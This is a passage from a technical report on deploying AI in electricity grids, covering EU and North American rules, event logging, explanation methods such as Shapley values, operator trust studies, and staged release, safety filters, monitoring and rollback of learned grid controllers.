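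One example in the Commission's draft is hard to reconcile with the amended law. The draft excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes because the Commission sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. But the amendment, adopted after the draft, covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, as a large blackout does. A learned model that calculates line ratings raises the same problem, because it is meant to improve efficiency but an error can overheat a line.

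The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle such arguments. It states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

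### What the act will require, and from when

The amendment postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 no utility has to meet them. A system already in use on the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawyers will probably argue about whether retraining a neural network counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a relay installed in November 2027 could stay exempt for decades.

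The act divides duties between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, here the utility. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but the act doesn't specify numerical values for relays or any other system.

*Article 12* of the amended act, as published by the Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric systems but not for those of electricity systems, so the provider must decide what an investigator might need. *Article 26*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires utilities to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

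Under the transparency rules in Article 13, the utility must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must include the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A neural network with no explanation function could therefore comply, as long as the utility can tell what its output means and when to distrust it.

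Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. Stopping an advisory model may mean closing a window on a screen, but stopping a relay removes one of a line's protections, which is safe only if another relay is working. Overseeing a relay also requires setting limits beforehand, being able to block the trip output, and reviewing each operation afterward.

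Article 86 of the act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because of a model's output therefore has no right to an explanation under that article.

### Rules and advice in North America

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends recording inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with an operator's. It also recommends that staff learn to check outputs against other evidence, such as voltage or vibration readings, and keep the skills to run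 equipment without AI.

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for explanations and to explore models that people can understand, but they call it an open question whether existing explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations (2024) is advisory, but NERC's binding reliability standards apply to equipment whether or not it contains a learned model. The disturbance-recording standard, PRC-002, requires owners of selected equipment to record waveforms and breaker positions, with clocks accurate to within 2 milliseconds, and to keep the data retrievable for ten days. Under PRC-004, owners generally have 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether their protection caused an incorrect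 operation. If it did, they must look for the cause but may eventually declare that they cannot find one. Neither standard requires owners to record a model's version or its score.

New York has gone furthest in asking utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). According to WXXI News, utilities had 60 days to file the first of their twice-yearly reports, which cover the types of AI they use and what they use them for. The regulators will use the reports to decide what further rules the state needs. Such an inventory could also provide the number of learned components in service, which the outage records lack.

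| Rule or advice | Status in December 2026 | Explanation of an individual output |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applying from 2 December 2027 | Not strictly required; the utility must be able to interpret the output |
| EU draft guidelines | Advice, in draft | Not their subject; they cover classification |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Recommended |
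| NERC's PRC-002 and PRC-004 | Binding | Not required; owners must record events and investigate incorrect operations |
| New York's reporting order | Binding on the state's utilities | Not the purpose; it collects information about uses and types of AI |

### Records that allow a replay

The most useful way to test an event record is to replay it. An engineer loads the stored version of the model, feeds in the recorded inputs and compares the new output with the recorded one. If the outputs differ, the record may be incomplete, or the computing hardware may have corrupted the original calculation.

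A replay works only if the record contains the inputs as the model received them, after any filtering or gap-filling. A separate waveform recorder might show a normal current while the model was receiving zeros. The record must also include the model's version, the operating threshold, the score, any warnings from the input checks, and a time from a synchronised clock. The score shows how close a decision was to the threshold. A fault detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports "no fault" at both 0.49 and 0.01, but only a score of 0.49 suggests that a slightly lower threshold would have caught a missed fault.

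Recording every waveform takes a lot of storage. A relay that samples six waveforms 6,400 times a second, at two bytes a sample, produces about 6.6 gigabytes a day, or 1.2 terabytes in six months. Its scores, at 400 decisions a second and four bytes each, would take about 25 gigabytes over the same six months. A utility could keep all the scores and save the waveforms only around events. But if only the learned relay can start a recording, a missed trip leaves no waveform, so the conventional relays and the breakers need to be able to start one too.

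Six months may also be too short. The final audit of the Chilean line's protection appeared more than eight months after the blackout, so the utility would have had to make an exception to keep the logs that long. Six months is inadequate for models that look for slow equipment defects. At North Hyde, more than six years passed between the first severe moisture reading and the fire. If a model had ranked that transformer as healthy, an investigator trying to find out why would have wanted the rankings for the whole period.

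*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. In a control room, for example, the log might show that the model issued a correct warning at 14:05, but not that the warning was hidden behind another window or that each of two operators thought the other was dealing with it. The record should therefore also include what was on the screen, who acknowledged the warning and what they did next.

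### Shapley values worked by hand

Many explanation tools divide a model's output among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularised their use in machine learning with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

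where n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S keep their real values and the others take values from ordinary records. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when input i arrives.

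Suppose a model raises an alarm on a transformer when its score passes 0.5. The model's two inputs, the hydrogen level in the oil and the oil temperature, are both high.

| Inputs with their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Hydrogen only | 0.30 |
| Temperature only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Hydrogen raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and by 0.70 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.90). Its share is the average, 0.45. Temperature adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the alarm score and the ordinary score.

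The result depends on which records count as ordinary. Suppose the engineer takes them from a heatwave, when healthy transformers had equally hot oil. Temperature's share then falls to zero, because replacing the real temperature with an ordinary one leaves it just as high, and hydrogen's share rises to 0.70. The transformer, the model and the alarm have not changed, so an explanation screen should state which records it uses for comparison.

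The calculation also becomes impractical with many inputs. Two inputs have four possible sets, but the 304 inputs of the boosted trees described earlier have about 3 × 10⁹¹. Software uses shortcuts for some models, including trees, and estimates the shares from samples for others. Mixing real and ordinary values can also create physically impossible records, such as a heavily loaded transformer with cold oil after a week of hot weather. The model's score on such a record means little, but it still affects the shares.

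A Shapley value describes the model's score, not the transformer's condition, so a drifting hydrogen sensor would produce the same Shapley values as a real defect.

### Counterfactuals, sensitivity factors and simple models

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it as a way to explain decisions without revealing how a model works. In the transformer example, the score falls to 0.20 if hydrogen is normal and to 0.30 if the temperature is normal, so either change would clear the alarm. The engineer can see from this that the alarm needs both high readings, which is not obvious from the shares of 0.45 and 0.35.

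However, counterfactuals can lead operators to the wrong remedy. Reducing the load, for example, could cool the oil and clear the alarm while the insulation continued to deteriorate. A counterfactual for a power-flow model must also satisfy the power balance. Telling an operator that a line would be safe if one busbar used 100 MW less is not useful unless the rest of the power flow is recalculated to match.

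Physical sensitivity factors describe the grid, not the model. One common factor gives the change in a line's flow for each megawatt moved from one generator to another. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW is expected to carry 1,060 MW. If generator A's factor for that line is 40%, cutting A by 150 MW and replacing that output from a generator elsewhere takes 60 MW off the line, which removes the overload. If the model recommends cutting generator B by 150 MW, and B's factor is only 10%, the line will still be 45 MW over its limit. The operator can use these factors to reject that advice in seconds without knowing anything about the neural network.

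The factors are approximations that hold near the grid's current state, and they are wrong if the layout data is wrong. Within those limits, a tester can also use them to check a surrogate model. If the factor is 0.4 but the surrogate's predicted flow changes by only 0.1 MW for each megawatt moved, the surrogate has probably learned the relationship badly, even if its average error is small.

The remaining option is a model simple enough to inspect, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted measurements. An engineer can read the whole rule and predict its output, so no separate explanation is needed. The model's size matters as much as its type. Logistic regression has a simple formula, but the version in the detector study had 304 inputs, many of them related, and few engineers could predict from its weights what it would do on an unfamiliar waveform.

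### Testing an explanation

An explanation can look sensible to an expert and still misdescribe the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Some methods produced much the same highlights after the classifier's trained weights were replaced with random ones. A tester can repeat this check on a grid model in an afternoon. If the explanations barely change, the method cannot be showing what the model learned.

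The tester can also replace the inputs that the explanation cites with ordinary values, measure the change in the score, and compare it with the change from replacing the same number of inputs chosen at random. In the transformer example, replacing the hydrogen value lowers the score by 0.70 and replacing the temperature value lowers it by 0.60. Both drops exceed the Shapley shares because the two inputs reinforce each other, so the tester should check whether the two methods rank the inputs in the same order more than whether the exact amounts match. Retraining the model without an input instead tests whether the other inputs contain the same information.

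The tester should also repeat the explanation after adding noise no larger than the sensors' normal error. If the alarm stays on in all 100 repeats but the leading cause is hydrogen in 55 and temperature in 45, the screen should show both without ranking them. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since a program that always listed hydrogen as the leading cause would also be stable.

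The most direct way to test an explanation is to change one sensor's readings in a recording, run the detector and check whether the explanation identifies that sensor. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes a similar test for industrial control systems, using recorded attacks in which the attacker's changes were known. The explanation methods did worse than earlier research had suggested. They were inaccurate when detectors tended to raise the alarm, either immediately or long after the attack began, and performed poorly when the attacker had changed an on-off device such as a pump. Combining several methods helped. Fung, Zeng and Bauer considered the methods more promising for later analysis than for real-time use, so the explanations may be more useful to engineers than to operators.

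The autoencoders for substation traffic need the same test. Their explanation is a list of the quantities they reconstructed poorly, but one abnormal input can also distort the reconstruction of others, so the largest error may not be where the problem started.

### Whether people catch more wrong recommendations

An explanation method can describe the model accurately and still lead operators to make worse decisions. Suppose operators in a training simulator receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. These figures are invented, but the danger is realistic.

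| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 88 |

The explanations improve the total from 78 to 88, but the operators also accept seven wrong recommendations instead of four. If each could overload a transformer, the explanations have made the control room less safe. The total alone would make the explanations look successful, so the tester has to report the acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately. A trial would need about 42 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their acceptance from 40 to 70%. It would need more if each operator judges several, because one person's decisions are not independent.

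Controlled trials of this kind with grid operators are hard to find. The closest evidence is from a factory experiment, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements of whether products had defects. Some saw only the AI's assessment, and others also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). This is good evidence for visual inspection, and it might carry over to infrared pictures of substation joints. But a worker can look at the highlighted spot to see whether the defect is there, while an operator who learns that a forecast depended mainly on humidity has nothing comparable to look at.

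Other experiments have found that explanations increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's simple formula predicted its output better but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

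The participants in both studies were not trained operators, and nothing serious depended on their answers. Experienced operators might be more suspicious, or they might be busier and less suspicious. The results at least mean that a utility should not count an explanation screen as a safeguard until it has tested the screen on its own staff.

Changing when operators see the model's advice may help more than changing how it is explained. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by giving their own answer first. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. An operator with five minutes could record an initial decision before seeing the model's, but one with 20 seconds probably could not.

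### Whether critical uses should require interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for requiring interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. She also disputed the common belief that simple models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful, well-structured inputs. Much grid data fits that description, including gas readings, temperatures and loads.

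Ease of repair also supports her argument. Engineers could correct a readable model much as they corrected the inverters after the Blue Cut fire, by changing one setting whose effects they could predict. A readable model would also make it easier for developers to answer the relay committee's request that they justify replacing a threshold with a network.

The opposing view is that a utility needs to know how often a component fails and what happens when it does, and that tests and independent safeguards can establish this without anyone understanding the weights. Conventional relays are readable in principle, yet the owner of the Chilean line still could not explain its false trip a month later. Simpler models can also be less accurate. In the detector study, a regulator who insisted on logistic regression for its readability would have accepted hundreds of times as many misses as with the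 boosted trees. Rudin could fairly reply that nobody in that study tried to design a good interpretable detector, but a utility has to choose among the detectors that exist.

The need for a readable model depends largely on whether the other safeguards are independent and which errors they stop. A solver check on every generator setting can catch a bad output however the network produced it, so there seems little need for a readable surrogate there. A backup relay limits the harm from a missed trip but not from a false one. If a learned relay controls a breaker directly, the only assurance against false trips is therefore its test record, which is rarely long enough. The argument for a readable model, or at least a readable rule that can block the trip, is much stronger for that use.

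## Releasing a model to the live grid and limiting its errors

A model that has passed its tests has no track record on the grid where it will run. A utility can build one by giving the model authority in stages, and can use separate checks to stop as many of its errors as possible.

### Four stages of authority

Stewart and colleagues recommend increasing a model's autonomy gradually. For the first months, nobody acts on its output. People then approve each action it recommends, and the utility automates specific functions only later. Before full automation, it seems prudent to add a stage in which the model controls a few assets within narrow limits. Jones and colleagues ask utilities to set in advance the thresholds for leaving a pilot, and to measure how well the existing method performs so that they can compare the model with it.

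Suppose a learned controller sets the output of 40 grid batteries every five minutes to keep nearby lines within their ratings. Each battery can supply or absorb up to 20 MW. One possible release plan, with invented figures, is:

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Stop conditions | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | This exact version has passed its offline, stress, fault-injection and closed-loop tests | More than 1 in 1,000 outputs late or missing; any effect on live systems | The engineer running the trial |
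| Advice with human approval | Three months in shadow, including heavy load; a known cause for every output that would have broken a limit in simulation | An approved action breaks a limit; operators accept planted errors in a training simulator | The operator, by rejecting the advice; the shift supervisor, by switching it off |
| Two batteries, changes of at most 2 MW a step | 500 approved actions with line flows close to the prediction; a successful rollback drill | Any broken limit; more than one switch to the fallback in a week | Any operator, with one command; the software, automatically |
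| More batteries, then larger changes | A summer and a winter on two batteries; closed-loop tests with all 40 | As above, or batteries that start to swing together | Any operator, with one command |

An operator who suspects a problem should be able to switch the model off without permission. Switching it back on should require approval from someone outside the team that built it.

A learned relay needs a different middle stage, because no operator can approve a trip within milliseconds. After shadow operation, the utility could let the learned relay open the breaker only when a conventional detector also finds a fault, while the existing relays can still trip the breaker on their own. The learned relay then cannot cause a false trip alone, and if it misses a fault, the existing relays still protect the line as they did before.

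### What shadow operation cannot show

In shadow operation, the model receives live data and software records its output, but nobody acts on the output. This works well for a demand forecast, because the forecast doesn't change the demand and meter readings soon show its error. It also works for a fault detector, but only until the detector would have tripped the breaker, because the live data after that point don't include the effect of the trip.

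A controller is harder to judge this way. Suppose a battery holds 40 MWh and the controller recommends discharging it at 20 MW in every step from 17:00 to 21:00. Nobody follows the recommendations, so the battery stays full and each one looks feasible, although together they add up to 80 MWh. With the controller in charge, the battery would have been empty by 19:00 unless the controller had changed its plan, and the trial doesn't show whether it would have done so.

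Comparing the controller's choices with the operators' is only a partial test. If they choose the same action 95% of the time, the records show how those actions turned out, but these are probably the easy cases. For the other 5%, the records show only the results of the operators' choices. A tester can run closed-loop simulations of both choices from each disagreement, but the results then depend on the simulator. The stage with two batteries partly tests that simulator. If a 2 MW change moves the flow on a line by half as much as predicted, the utility should find out why before going further.

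A model that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces about 26,000 in a three-month trial, but consecutive recommendations are far from independent, and a trial from April to June includes no winter peak.

The approval stage has a similar gap, because outcomes can be observed only for advice that operators accept, and they tend to accept advice that matches what they would have done anyway. Their reasons for rejecting the rest are worth recording.

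### Checks on each command

Suppose the controller now runs all 40 batteries and issues a command for one of them to go from zero to 15 MW. Software can check the command in several steps before it leaves the control room.

1. **Inputs.** The measurements must be present, recent and within the tested conditions. If one is missing or frozen, the software discards the controller's output.
2. **Output limits.** The command must respect the battery's rating, its stored energy and the largest change allowed in one step. Supplying 15 MW for five minutes takes 1.25 MWh, so a battery holding 1 MWh fails this check. A proof made before release can cover some fixed limits, but not a quantity such as stored energy that was outside the proof.
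3. **Physical simulation.** The software runs the power-flow check described earlier and repeats it for the loss of any one line.
4. **Time-out.** If these steps take longer than, say, ten seconds, the software discards the command because the grid may have changed. The battery's own controller also lets each command expire after six minutes, so a frozen program in the control room cannot hold the battery at 15 MW all night.

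After the command takes effect, an independent relay with its own sensors still disconnects the battery if there is a short circuit or severe overcurrent. The simulation is still necessary because the relay acts only after the current has become dangerous, and it may never respond to a modest overload on a distant line.

If any check fails, the fallback takes over. Jones and colleagues suggest conservative, rule-based operation as an alternative to halting, and ask utilities to define a safe state for each application. Holding a battery's last command may drain it, while dropping its output to zero may remove the power that was keeping a line below its limit. Reducing the output gradually to zero over ten minutes, with an alarm to the operator, is probably safer than either.

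The fallback also has to work when every battery uses it at once. If a lost data link made all 40 batteries drop from 20 MW to zero together, the grid would lose 800 MW, more than was lost when inverters misread the frequency during the Blue Cut fire. The batteries could start their return to zero at different times, and a tester should cut the link in a closed-loop simulation to see whether this is enough.

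According to Stewart and colleagues, some utilities also use a watchdog that tracks a model's processing time and the health of its input data. They propose checking each recommendation against simple rules, which utilities could relax as trust grows. Relaxing the rules needs care, because a good record reflects both the controller and the checks. If the checks rejected 30 commands in a good year, those 30 bad commands would have gone through without them.

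### A safety filter around a learned controller

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a physical check of this kind in simulation. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, could either disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action, a filter simulated the next step and rejected the action if any line would exceed 98% of its rating. In the version in the appendix, when the filter rejected an action, the controller did nothing.

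Malik compared an ordinary learned controller with a two-level one, where a learned policy picks a general action and a lower layer carries it out. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line as a fraction of that line's rating, averaged over the runs.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, no forced outage | Ordinary, no filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
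| | Ordinary, with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| | Random "safe" actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Ordinary, no filter | 50.4 | 1.21 | None |
| | Ordinary, with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Ordinary, no filter | 200.0 | 0.88 | None |
| | Filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
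| | Two-level, no filter | 200.0 | 0.98 | None |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The filter helped most clearly after a forced outage, when it roughly tripled the ordinary controller's survival. The two-level controller did even better, but its filter rejected only one action every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller. Testing the two-level controller without a filter would have settled this, but the outage test did not include that case.

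On the large grid, every controller completed all 200 steps, even the one with neither a filter nor a second level, so those runs were too easy to show that the filter prevents failures. A controller that always does nothing would have been a useful baseline in every test, especially because the two-level controller may rarely have acted.

The numbers also need replication. Malik gives 10.0 rejections per run in one place and 12.4 in another for what seems to be the same test. The paper describes the large grid as having 59 lines and 118 busbars, although connecting 118 busbars takes at least 117 lines. The text still contains a drafting note about missing figures.

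Even with the filter on, peak loading after an outage averaged 1.14, although Malik describes safety as a condition that the filter enforces whatever the controller does. Part of that loading comes from the outage itself, which can overload a line before the controller acts. The rule for rejected actions may have made it worse. If an outage leaves a line at 1.30 times its rating and the best available action would bring it down to 1.05, the filter rejects the action and leaves the line at 1.30. A filter should compare the result of each action with the result of doing nothing.

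The filter also has the weakness of looking only one step ahead. The random actions appear to have passed the same filter, yet the grid failed about halfway through the run on average. Disconnecting a line can be harmless in the next step but leave too little capacity for later steps. Malik proposes, as future work, looking several steps ahead.

### When the filter's model is wrong

The filter in these tests used the simulator's own grid model, so its predictions were about as good as they could be. A filter on a live grid relies on estimated voltages, recorded breaker positions and calculated line ratings, any of which may be wrong.

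If the safety check's model underestimates line loading by 5%, a line that would reach 103% of its rating appears to reach 98%, and the action passes. Lowering the threshold to 95% would correct for an error of that size but would also reject more safe actions. No reasonable margin would correct for larger errors. With the overestimated line rating from the start of this report, a line 20% over its true limit appears to be at 96% and passes a 100% threshold.

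Malik notes that a real filter would need a fast surrogate model or a conservative approximation. A surrogate would bring back the errors near safety limits that the filter is supposed to catch. The tester can measure the effect of model errors by giving the filter a deliberately wrong grid model while keeping the simulated grid correct. Useful test cases include a missing line, ratings 10% too high and measurements one step old. For each, the tester counts the dangerous actions the filter allows and the safe ones it rejects.

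### Errors that pass both the model and the check

The chance that a wrong action reaches the grid is

P(model wrong) × P(check misses it, given that the model is wrong)

Suppose the controller is wrong once in 1,000 actions and the check misses 1% of wrong actions. If the two fail independently, one action in 100,000 is an undetected error. At 288 actions a day, that is about one a year.

Now suppose that one current sensor gives a bad reading during one action in 10,000. The controller then always chooses a wrong action, and the check always accepts it because the check uses the same reading. The controller's total error rate is still one in 1,000, so it makes 1,000 errors in a million actions, and the bad sensor causes 100 of them. The check accepts all 100 of those and nine of the other 900. In total, 109 wrong actions pass the check, or about one in 9,200 actions, which is about 11 times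 the rate in the independent case.

This gives about 11 undetected errors a year, and ten of them could occur within one hour because sensor faults tend to persist. Ten wrong commands in the same direction may do far more damage than ten spread over the year.

A better check of the same kind hardly helps. Cutting its miss rate for the other errors from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total missed from 109 to about 101. If comparing the reading with an independent sensor catches 90% of the bad readings, the total falls to 19. A tester who uses only healthy sensors will measure a 1% miss rate and won't find the problem.

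### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late

After release, the utility has to watch for distribution shift. Tracking the model's errors can reveal a shift, but this can be slow even when the right answers arrive daily. Suppose a demand forecast's daily error has a standard deviation of 2%, and new electric heating adds a steady bias of 1%. The average error over n days has a standard error of 2/√n percent, so the bias reaches three standard errors only after 36 days. Detection takes longer if errors on neighbouring days are similar.

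For some changes, the utility can update a model without waiting for statistics. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a new solar farm, which a forecasting model has to take into account. The utility knows the connection date, so it can update and retest the model before then.

A utility may not learn for years whether a model was right about an equipment defect. In the earlier transformer example, three defects a year depend on the model for detection. A model that had started to miss half of them would still have a one-in-eight chance of missing none in a given year. The utility therefore also needs earlier signals, such as changes in the inputs, the spread of the model's scores, or the number of outputs that the checks reject. These can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

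Delayed outcome data can also be misleading. If an alarm prompts a repair that prevents a transformer from failing, a careless record will list the alarm as false. Retraining on such records teaches the model to ignore real defects. Stewart and colleagues warn of a similar effect, in which maintenance work biases a model towards ignoring unusual readings. The record should therefore include both what the crew found and whether the transformer later failed.

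### Versions, retesting and rollback

A version of a model includes the trained weights, the operating threshold, the input scaling, the surrounding code and the grid data used by the checks. If engineers install new weights with the old scaling, every input may be wrong even though each file is valid. The utility should test and release these parts together under one version number, and use a checksum to confirm that the installed files are the ones it tested.

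| Change | Tests to repeat before wider use |
|---|---|
| Retrained weights | All offline and closed-loop tests, compared case by case with the old version; then a new period in shadow |
| New operating threshold | False trips, missed trips and delay on unused events |
| New line, solar farm or relay setting | Stress tests and closed-loop tests with the new grid, including the filter's grid model |
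| New sensor, clock or communications equipment | Fault injection and timing tests |
| Changed filter or fallback | Dangerous actions accepted, safe actions rejected, and a forced switch to the fallback |

Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating perhaps once a year, or after major system changes. More frequent retraining keeps a model closer to current conditions but gives each version a shorter record. A controller retrained every month takes at most about 8,600 actions between retrainings. Even if those actions were independent and free of errors, the rule of three would only bound its error rate at about one in 2,900. Frequent retraining is easier to justify for a forecasting model, whose errors appear within a day, than for a relay.

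When a new version works badly, the utility needs to return to the old one quickly. In a rollback drill, an operator orders the change without warning and the tester measures how long it takes to get valid outputs from the old version. A drill can show that the old version no longer accepts the current data, for instance because a new substation has added inputs. Some drills should remove the model entirely, so that staff keep practising the work it has taken over. Rollback can't undo what the model has already done, so a battery it drained by mistake will still need recharging.

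Incident reviews should cover near misses as well as damage, because a rejected command or an unexpected switch to the fallback may have the same cause as a later accident. Reviewers need to replay the event from its records to establish whether the error came from the data, the model, a check or the human response. They should then add the case to the tests for later versions and warn every site that runs the same version. Stewart and colleagues propose a committee within the utility to review the AI's results and any incidents.

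### Testing by outside laboratories

A utility that buys a model may not have the data or staff to repeat the vendor's tests. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes Testing for AI Grid Resilience, an Idaho National Laboratory programme intended to help. At its first workshop, many vendors and manufacturers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. The laboratory and industry partners then started the AMARANTH project with funding from the US Department of Energy.

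TAIGR is voluntary and is modelled on CyTRICS, which tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. TAIGR can use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which operates at up to 138 kilovolts. In August 2025, the programme's working groups had not yet developed the test procedures. The laboratory does not appear to have published any results by December 2026, so TAIGR does not yet provide evidence that any particular product is reliable.

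Idaho National Laboratory's *A.I. Analyses* catalogues AI features in grid software, based on vendors' public claims. The laboratory has not tested these claims and warns that marketing material may overstate what products can do.

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, another outside service, which already lets utilities and vendors upload a model, subject it to simulated attacks and compare it with others. In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced an extension called Stormbreaker for language models and AI agents. Mjölnir measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model or extract private data from it. A fault detector could do well on both measures and still miss too many ordinary faults, so the utility would still need the detector tests described earlier. Any outside result also applies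 only to the version the laboratory received, not to one the utility later retrains on its own data.
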